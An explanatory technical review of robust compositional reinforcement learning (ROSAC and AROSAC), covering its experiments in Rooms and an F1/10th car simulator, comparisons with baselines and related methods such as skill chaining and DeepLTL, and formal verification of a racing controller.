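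The other environment is a publicly available simulator of the F1/10th car. Jothimurugan and colleagues assume that the controller can tell when a segment ends. They cite earlier work on the same car in which Ivanov and colleagues trained a separate network to detect this.

Jothimurugan et al. test the trained policies on sequences of up to 5 subtasks in Rooms and up to 25 in F1/10th. They measure the average number of subtasks completed and estimate the probability of completing the full 5 or 25, averaging results over 10 training runs in Rooms and 5 in F1/10th. The algorithms maximise discounted reward instead, but this should mostly agree with both measures when the completion bonus is large.

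Two test adversaries supply the sequences. The random adversary picks every subtask with equal probability. The other uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which tries many sequences against the trained policies and spends more trials on those whose first subtasks have led to failures. This adversary scores 1 when it picks a subtask that the policy cannot complete within a fixed time, and 0 otherwise. Because MCTS looks for a bad sequence rather than a bad reply to each exit state, this test is closer to $J$ than to the game value.

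### The baselines

The paper compares ROSAC and AROSAC with four other methods.

NAIVE trains each policy only to complete its own subtask, from starting states that the experimenters chose by hand. DAGGER does the same but gets its starting states by dataset aggregation. It is named after the imitation-learning procedure, although it uses no expert here. DAGGER is AROSAC without the final reward for the worst successor. In the published code, *Framework for Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, the commands for DAGGER and AROSAC differ by one option.

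Ryan Lowe and colleagues introduced MADDPG, a general method for games with several learning players, in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017). It trains one policy for the agent and another for the adversary. Each policy has a critic, a value network that receives both players' actions.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues introduced PAIRED in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020). They observed that an adversary trained only to minimise the learner's reward tends to build impossible environments, such as mazes with unreachable goals. PAIRED therefore trains a second agent, the antagonist, and rewards the adversary for the gap between the antagonist's score and the learner's. An impossible maze produces no gap, so the adversary earns no reward for building it. ROSAC's adversary does minimise reward, so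 a subtask that no policy can complete would always be its best choice. The method therefore relies on the user to supply feasible subtasks.

| | starting states of each subtask | what an exit is worth | based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSAC | reached during whole runs | value under the worst successor | SAC |
| AROSAC | pool of earlier exits | value under the worst successor | SAC |
| DAGGER | pool of earlier exits | nothing beyond the subtask | SAC |
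| NAIVE | chosen by hand | nothing beyond the subtask | SAC |
| MADDPG | reached during whole runs | depends on a trained adversary | DDPG |
| PAIRED | reached during whole runs | depends on a trained adversary | PPO |

(DDPG and PPO are other standard algorithms for training neural-network policies.)

### Results

Jothimurugan and colleagues present the results as learning curves, with no table of final values. ROSAC does best in both environments, and AROSAC comes next. Both algorithms clearly beat all four baselines, even against the random adversary.

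The most informative comparison is between AROSAC and DAGGER, because both train from the exits their policies reach and differ only in how they value those exits. DAGGER's policies could not complete long sequences of subtasks. Jothimurugan and colleagues attribute this mostly to exits that make the next subtask difficult. In Rooms, for example, the robot sometimes left through the left half of an exit, which made it hard to reach the right-hand exit of the next room. Training from a broader set of starting points was therefore not enough without some look-ahead to later subtasks.

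DAGGER doesn't look ahead at all, so its failure is evidence for looking ahead, but it doesn't show that the policy has to plan for the *worst* successor. A learner that averaged over the three possible directions would also lose reward by leaving on the left, since it would have to go right a third of the time. The obvious way to test whether the minimum does better than the average is to swap one for the other in ROSAC's target and change nothing else, but the paper doesn't make this comparison.

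The paper's one ablation, a test that removes a single component, doesn't settle this either. It sets $\varepsilon$ to 1 in Rooms, so the next subtask during training is always random, but the target still takes the minimum over successors. The ablation therefore changes only which states the agent practises from. This version also learned good policies but needed more steps, which shows that practice on the hardest continuations speeds up learning. The gain was in the early phase, since the plots for this test cover only about the first 25,000 steps, against some 300,000 in the main Rooms experiment.

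MADDPG did poorly although it plays the same game as ROSAC. Jothimurugan and colleagues blame unstable training, because each player faces an opponent whose policy keeps changing. That can only be part of the explanation, since stability was a main reason for MADDPG's design. According to *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, the environment stays the same for a critic that has every player's action, even while the policies change. (The remedy is incomplete, as the value of an action still depends on what the opponent will do later.)

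The comparison with MADDPG also varies more than the treatment of the adversary. MADDPG used one network for all subtasks, with a label for the current subtask in its input, while every other method used a separate network for each subtask. MADDPG is not the strongest multi-agent method available, either. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it as no longer widely used because newer methods often perform better, although that judgement concerns players who cooperate.

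The paper suggests two likely reasons for PAIRED's weak results. PAIRED has no compositional way of training the subtasks, so it performs poorly on long sequences, and the version in the experiments used PPO, which learns less from each step than SAC does in these environments. PPO needs new samples for each update, whereas SAC can reuse old ones. The experimenters could have removed this difference, because PAIRED works with any reinforcement learning algorithm, as Dennis and colleagues point out. Because they didn't, the results don't show how much of the gap comes from PAIRED's adversary. The related-work section also cites the experiments as evidence that a single policy does not scale to long tasks, but PAIRED had one network per subtask here, so only the MADDPG results are relevant to that claim.

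AROSAC's intended advantage over ROSAC is parallel training, but the paper doesn't report how much time this saves. The plots show progress by simulation steps, and AROSAC does worse by that measure. One plausible cause is that AROSAC updates its exit values only once per round, and in the first round these values come from untrained networks, whereas ROSAC uses its latest estimates throughout.

### How hard the test sequences were

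All the methods performed about as well against MCTS as against the random adversary. Jothimurugan and colleagues explain that with so few subtasks, random sequences often contain a difficult combination, such as a right after a left in Rooms. Such combinations are indeed common. Of the 243 possible sequences of five directions, 99 (41 per cent) contain a right immediately after a left. On a random 25-segment track, any given ordered pair of different segment types has about a 64 per cent chance of appearing.

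But these figures don't fully explain the similarity. Suppose a set of policies always fails on right after left and never fails otherwise. It would complete 59 per cent of random five-room sequences and none of those that a competent adversary picks. Similar scores are more likely if the policies fail on most sequences or on hardly any, or if the search missed the worst ones. The weak baselines probably fail on most sequences. For ROSAC, similar scores are evidence of robustness only if the search was thorough.

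Tree search can find bad sequences but cannot prove that no worse one exists. The experimenters could have avoided this problem in Rooms by testing all 243 sequences, a hundred times each if necessary. For the car, there are about $3 \times 10^{17}$ possible 25-segment tracks, so search is the only option and the true worst case remains unknown.

All of these tests took place in simulation. A real car would add sensor noise, delays and tyres that grip differently from the model, any of which could lead to exit states that never came up in training. Some recent evidence from hardware supports training by subtask, though with a different method and without an adversary. *Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation* (2026) reports tests of a real robot on 13 tasks of two to five steps each. A system that carried out one subtask at a time made more progress on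 average than one fine-tuned on full instructions. The paper attributes part of the advantage to a wider range of starting states in training, but it did not measure performance on the worst sequence.

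## Which new tasks the method covers, and other ways to cover them

A new task may put known subtasks in a new order, include a subtask the agent has never practised, or have a goal that isn't a fixed sequence of subtasks. ROSAC and AROSAC train policies for new orders, but the other two cases take more work.

The method handles new lengths as well as new orders, because Jothimurugan and colleagues define a task as an infinite sequence of subtasks and no policy depends on how many are left. An engineer with the five policies for the car can run them on a track designed after training, without retraining, as long as the controller can tell which segment the car is in. The car may still fail. If it has a 99 per cent chance of completing each segment, regardless of the earlier ones, it completes 25 segments in 78 per cent of runs and 100 segments in only 37 per cent.

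Now suppose the new track has a hairpin bend. There is no policy for it, and training one may not be enough, because the other five policies never had to leave the car in a state from which it could take a hairpin. In the exact version of the method, the old policies stay optimal if, from every exit state, the hairpin is no harder than the hardest old subtask that could come next. Otherwise the hairpin lowers the value of some exit states, and the old policies may have to change too.

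Jothimurugan and colleagues say that relying on a fixed, user-supplied set of subtasks is a potential limitation. They suggest combining their approach with option discovery, in which a program finds useful subtasks itself. The discovery method would have to supply a reward function and a set of final states for each subtask, and each subtask it added could change which successor is worst.

### Goals with a choice or a safety condition

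In the nine-room task from the DiRL paper, the robot can go through either of two corners but must avoid an obstacle throughout. ROSAC and AROSAC cannot represent the choice of corners, because a task in their model is a single sequence of subtasks that the environment fixes.

One could add a DiRL-style planner, though Jothimurugan and colleagues do not test this. The planner would turn the formula into a graph whose paths are sequences of known subtasks, such as up and then right, or right and then up. Unlike in DiRL, the policies would already exist, so the planner could simulate each sequence and keep the one that succeeds most often. With 400 simulated runs per sequence, the standard error of the estimated success rate is at most 2.5 percentage points. A formula with many choices has too many paths to simulate each one, so the planner would have to add up edge weights, as DiRL does. Those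 weights would still depend on the path taken so far, though perhaps less than in DiRL, since robust policies should avoid the worst exit states.

The planner shouldn't use ROSAC's value networks to rank sequences of subtasks. The networks estimate the reward assuming the worst subtask always comes next, which isn't true when the planner chooses the order.

A safety condition is harder to add after training. A policy that learned to leave by the left exit before anyone specified an obstacle may drive through it. The planner can reject sequences in which this happens too often, but it can't make the policy steer around the obstacle. That requires adding the obstacle to the reward and training again, which in effect makes "leave by the left exit and avoid the obstacle" a new subtask.

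### Discounted reward and the chance of success

The planner can't skip the simulations and rely on the game value, because that value is only a lower bound on the discounted reward for every sequence, and the discounted reward can be high even when the chance of finishing is low.

Discounting can make a fast run earn more than a slow run that completes more subtasks. For example, with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$ and counting only completion bonuses, policies that complete two segments in 50 steps each and always crash in the third earn $0.99^{50} + 0.99^{100} = 0.97$ bonuses. Policies that take 100 steps per segment and never crash earn only $0.37 + 0.13 + 0.05 + \dots = 0.58$ bonuses, even on an endless track. According to Jothimurugan and colleagues, a large enough bonus guarantees that runs with more completed subtasks earn more. That is right for runs at the same pace, but here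 a larger bonus multiplies both totals equally and so cannot reverse their order. A discount factor of 0.999 does reverse it, with 1.86 bonuses for the fast policies and 9.5 for the slow ones.

A higher discount factor isn't a general remedy, however. In their 2025 tutorial, Jothimurugan and his co-authors describe an agent with two actions. One takes it to the goal immediately with probability one half and otherwise leaves it stuck for good. The other takes it to a waiting state, from which it moves on to the goal with a small probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, so it is certain to arrive eventually. If every step at the goal pays 1, the values of the two actions are

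$$\frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\varepsilon\gamma^2}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma\varepsilon)}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the gamble is worth 4.5 and the certain route 0.74. For any discount factor there is an $\varepsilon$ small enough to make the gamble look better, and a learner that doesn't know the environment can't tell which discount factor is safe.

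The tutorial also shows that the problem disappears if the task has a deadline of $H$ steps. If the reward is 1 at the deadline for success and 0 for failure, the policy with the highest expected reward is also the most likely to succeed. But a reward that arrives only at the end gives a learner little guidance. The subtask policies would also need to take the remaining time into account, which the policies in the 2023 paper don't do.

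### The price of preparing for the worst

Preparing for every possible next subtask lowers the success rate when the actual order is easy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car leaving a bend in the middle of the track gets through the next bend 95 per cent of the time, whichever way it turns. If the car leaves on the left, its chance is 99 per cent before a right-hand bend and 80 per cent before a left-hand one. If it leaves on the right, these chances are reversed. The worst-case learner chooses the middle, so the car finishes a track of 25 bends in 28 per cent of runs. A controller that knew the map and chose the better side each time would finish in 78 per cent.

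The minimum over successors does not account for all of this loss. A learner that averaged over left and right would also choose the middle, because 95 is more than 89.5, the average of 99 and 80. If the policies also received the next segment as an input, they could choose their exits to suit it and avoid much of the loss. The adversary would then have to choose each segment one step earlier.

A second problem is specific to the minimum. If some successor is nearly impossible from every exit, the minimum is low for all of them and no longer distinguishes good exits from bad ones. The following values are again invented.

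| next subtask | value of exit A | value of exit B |
|---|---|---|
| left | 30 | 10 |
| right | 28 | 12 |
| a nearly impossible turn | 1 | 1 |
| minimum | 1 | 1 |

Exit A is far better for both of the subtasks that the agent can complete, yet the two exits give the same training target. The agent also gets less practice on those two subtasks, because ROSAC usually continues an episode with the subtask that has the lowest estimated value, which here is the impossible turn.

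The simplest fix is to remove that turn from the set of subtasks. Another would be to judge an exit by how far it falls short of the best exit for each successor. Exit B falls short by 20 for left and 16 for right, while exit A never falls short. PAIRED rewards its adversary for a similar gap, but Jothimurugan and colleagues don't try using one in their own target.

### Other ways to make subtasks fit together

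Researchers have tackled the problem in other ways. In *Robustly Learning Composable Options in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bagaria, Senthil and colleagues use skill chaining, which trains for a single chain of skills. In *DeepLTL*, Jackermeier and Abate (2024) give one policy the upcoming steps as an input. *Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation* tests robots that carry out one instruction at a time and adds training from a wider range of starting states.

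| | what it trains | what is new at test time | do later steps shape the current policy? | what the tests measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| robust subtask learning | one policy per subtask | order and length | yes, through the worst successor | subtasks completed, in simulation |
| skill chaining | a chain of skills towards a goal | no new task | yes, through the next skill | success in simulated mazes |
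| DeepLTL | one policy for many sequences | the logical formula | yes, through the steps ahead | chance and speed of satisfying formulas |
| subtask-level robot execution | one policy for many single instructions | the order of known skills | no | ordered success in simulation, progress on a real robot |

**Skill chaining**, introduced by George Konidaris and Andrew Barto in 2009, works backwards from a goal. The agent first learns a skill that reaches the goal from nearby, and trains a classifier to predict which states that skill succeeds from. Those states become the target of a new skill, and the process repeats until the chain reaches the start. Each skill therefore learns to end where its successor can begin, while ROSAC aims for end states from which every possible successor can begin.

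A skill's target moves whenever the classifier for the next skill changes. To deal with this problem, Bagaria and colleagues use two classifiers for each skill. A cautious one, which is unlikely to shrink, defines the target for the preceding skill, while a more generous one lets the agent try the skill from new places. Their policies can also aim at any chosen state in the target region, so they remain useful when the target changes. They tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot in mazes where it was rewarded only for reaching the goal. In the two hardest mazes, their method reached the goal, but none of the earlier methods they compared it with ever did. But each chain was built for one maze and one goal, so the experiments don't show whether the skills would work in another order.

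**DeepLTL**, by Jackermeier and Abate, specifies tasks in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language with operators such as "eventually", "always" and "until". Unlike DiRL's language, LTL can express tasks that never end, such as repeatedly visiting a blue region and a green region while avoiding yellow. DeepLTL translates a formula into an automaton, a graph that records how much of the task the agent has done. It then lists the ways to satisfy the formula from the current point, each as a sequence of conditions to reach and conditions to avoid.

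During training, a single policy learns to follow many such sequences. Its input is the state and an encoding of the upcoming conditions. At test time, the program picks the sequence with the highest estimated value, follows it until the automaton changes state, and then picks again. It can therefore handle a formula with alternatives or safety conditions without a separate planner or retraining, provided the formula refers only to conditions the policy has trained on.

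Suppose the agent must reach a blue region and then a green one. A policy that considers only the current step goes to the nearest blue region, even if another is much closer to green. The DeepLTL policy has green in its input and can choose the better one. Jackermeier and Abate report that it satisfies new formulas more often and more efficiently than earlier methods. (*Generalization of Compositional Tasks with Logical Specification via Implicit Planning* (2024) has the same aim and uses a hierarchical learner.)

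DeepLTL maximises average performance over a distribution of formulas, so it doesn't guard against poor performance on the worst one. It also uses discounted reward, and Jackermeier and Abate accept a slightly lower chance of success in exchange for speed. Another drawback is that it takes the sequence as an input. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) studies robot policies that receive a whole list of subtasks. Ten choices at each of five places give 100,000 lists, and a policy may do worse on lists missing from its training data. ROSAC's policies never receive the list, so an unfamiliar list can affect them only through the states in which they start.

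The right approach depends largely on when the agent is told its task. A car with a map of the track can plan its exit from each bend to suit the next one, so it has little reason to prepare for every possible bend. A household robot that gets each order only after finishing the last one can't use a policy that depends on the coming steps.

The 2025 tutorial lists DeepLTL under generalization but leaves out the 2023 paper, perhaps because robust subtask learning starts from a sequence rather than a logical formula. The tutorial also lists *Inductive Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Specifications* (2024), which cites the 2023 paper.

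*Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation* tests vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Its simulated benchmark has 19 pairs of familiar skills, such as placing a cup on a coaster and then bread in a basket. The best model, Motus, averaged 89 per cent success on 50 skills attempted separately. At that rate, it would complete two in a row about 79 per cent of the time if the first skill didn't affect the second. It completed 19.7 per cent, even when the experimenters supplied the correct order and the moment to switch. The same second skill could succeed after one skill and fail after another.

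The study's remedy is to continue training each skill from states like those in which other skills end. On a different model, this raised the success rate for pairs of skills from 2.6 to 18.2 per cent. Random changes to the starting states gave only 4.2 per cent. Returning the robot arm to its standard position between skills gave 9.5 per cent, so the arm's position was only part of the problem. The objects were also in different positions from those in the next skill's training.

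This is close to the DAGGER baseline in the 2023 paper, because the new starting states help the second skill but training still doesn't reward the first skill for ending in a state that suits the second. After the extra training, the second skill still failed in 60 per cent of the cases where the first had succeeded. Some of these failures may have begun in states from which no policy could have succeeded, but the study doesn't count them separately. Adding a worst-case value at the end of each skill would be a natural thing to try.

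The real robot learned 16 skills, and the experimenters tried each of its 13 test sequences five times. They scored progress, with credit for partial completion, so 0.5 on a two-step task means the robot finished only the first step. The robot scored 0.67 on average when it carried out one subtask at a time. The same kind of model scored 0.16 when it received the full instruction, and 0.35 after further training on some full sequences. On the four sequences least like that further training, carrying out one subtask at a time scored 0.77, compared with about 0.05 when the model received the full instruction.

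The lowest score for subtask-level execution was 0.34, on a sequence in which the robot opened a drawer, took out a plastic fruit and put it back. The experimenters point out that their conclusions concern new combinations of known skills and don't extend to new skills.

### Proof instead of testing

Testing can't rule out failure on a sequence that nobody tried. For the race car, Ivanov and colleagues instead proved in 2021 that a controller was safe on every track made of the five segments. Jothimurugan, a coauthor, presents the work in chapter 7 of his dissertation.

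The proof gives each segment a pre-region, a set of states in which the car may enter, and a post-region, a set of states in which it may leave. It has two conditions:

- *Safety and progress within a segment*: from every state in the pre-region, the controller brings the car to the post-region in a limited time without hitting a wall.
- *Safety at the switch*: every state in the post-region lies, after the change of coordinates, in the pre-region of every segment that could come next.

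If the car starts in a pre-region, the first condition guarantees that it safely reaches a post-region, and the second guarantees that it is then in the next pre-region. The same argument applies to each later segment, so it works for any number of segments in any order. Like the minimum in ROSAC's target, the switching condition covers all successors, but it also has to hold for every state in the region, not just on average.

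Ivanov and colleagues used a program to choose the regions automatically. It starts with a candidate box of states for each region and runs the controller from random points inside. If a run from one box ends outside the box where it should arrive, the program enlarges the second box. It stops if a box would have to include a state known to lead to a crash. For the laser-guided car, it found a pre-region 8 centimetres wide on a track 1.5 metres wide, with a heading within a quarter of a degree of straight ahead. The same pre-region worked for all five segments.

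A tool called Verisig then checked the first condition. It computes an approximate set containing every state the car could reach, and the approximation error grows over time. Splitting the track into segments limits this error by keeping each calculation short. The team still had to divide the starting region of each turn into 1,000 pieces, and each piece took 6 to 12 hours on average, depending on the turn. The four turns took about 36,500 hours of computation in total. The problem was also simpler than in the 2023 experiments, with 21 laser readings instead of 1,081 and a constant throttle. The guarantee holds for the mathematical model of the car, and a real car may behave differently.

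The team repeated the procedure three or four times with different rewards before the controllers passed verification. The reward for an ordinary right turn had separate parts for before, during and after the bend. The last part penalised distance from the middle of the lane, so that the car would finish where the next segment could begin.

Worst-case training might save some of that work, because the value of the worst successor already penalises exits that make the next segment difficult. No published experiment discussed here shows such a saving, and there are two reasons to doubt that it would be large. A policy trained with ROSAC may still crash occasionally if its expected reward is high enough, but a single crash from inside the pre-region invalidates the proof. Verification was also manageable because the car finished within a narrow range of states, and ROSAC's objective does not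 reward that. A direct test would be to train the 21-reading controller with ROSAC's target, run the same search for regions, and count the attempts needed before Verisig verifies the result.
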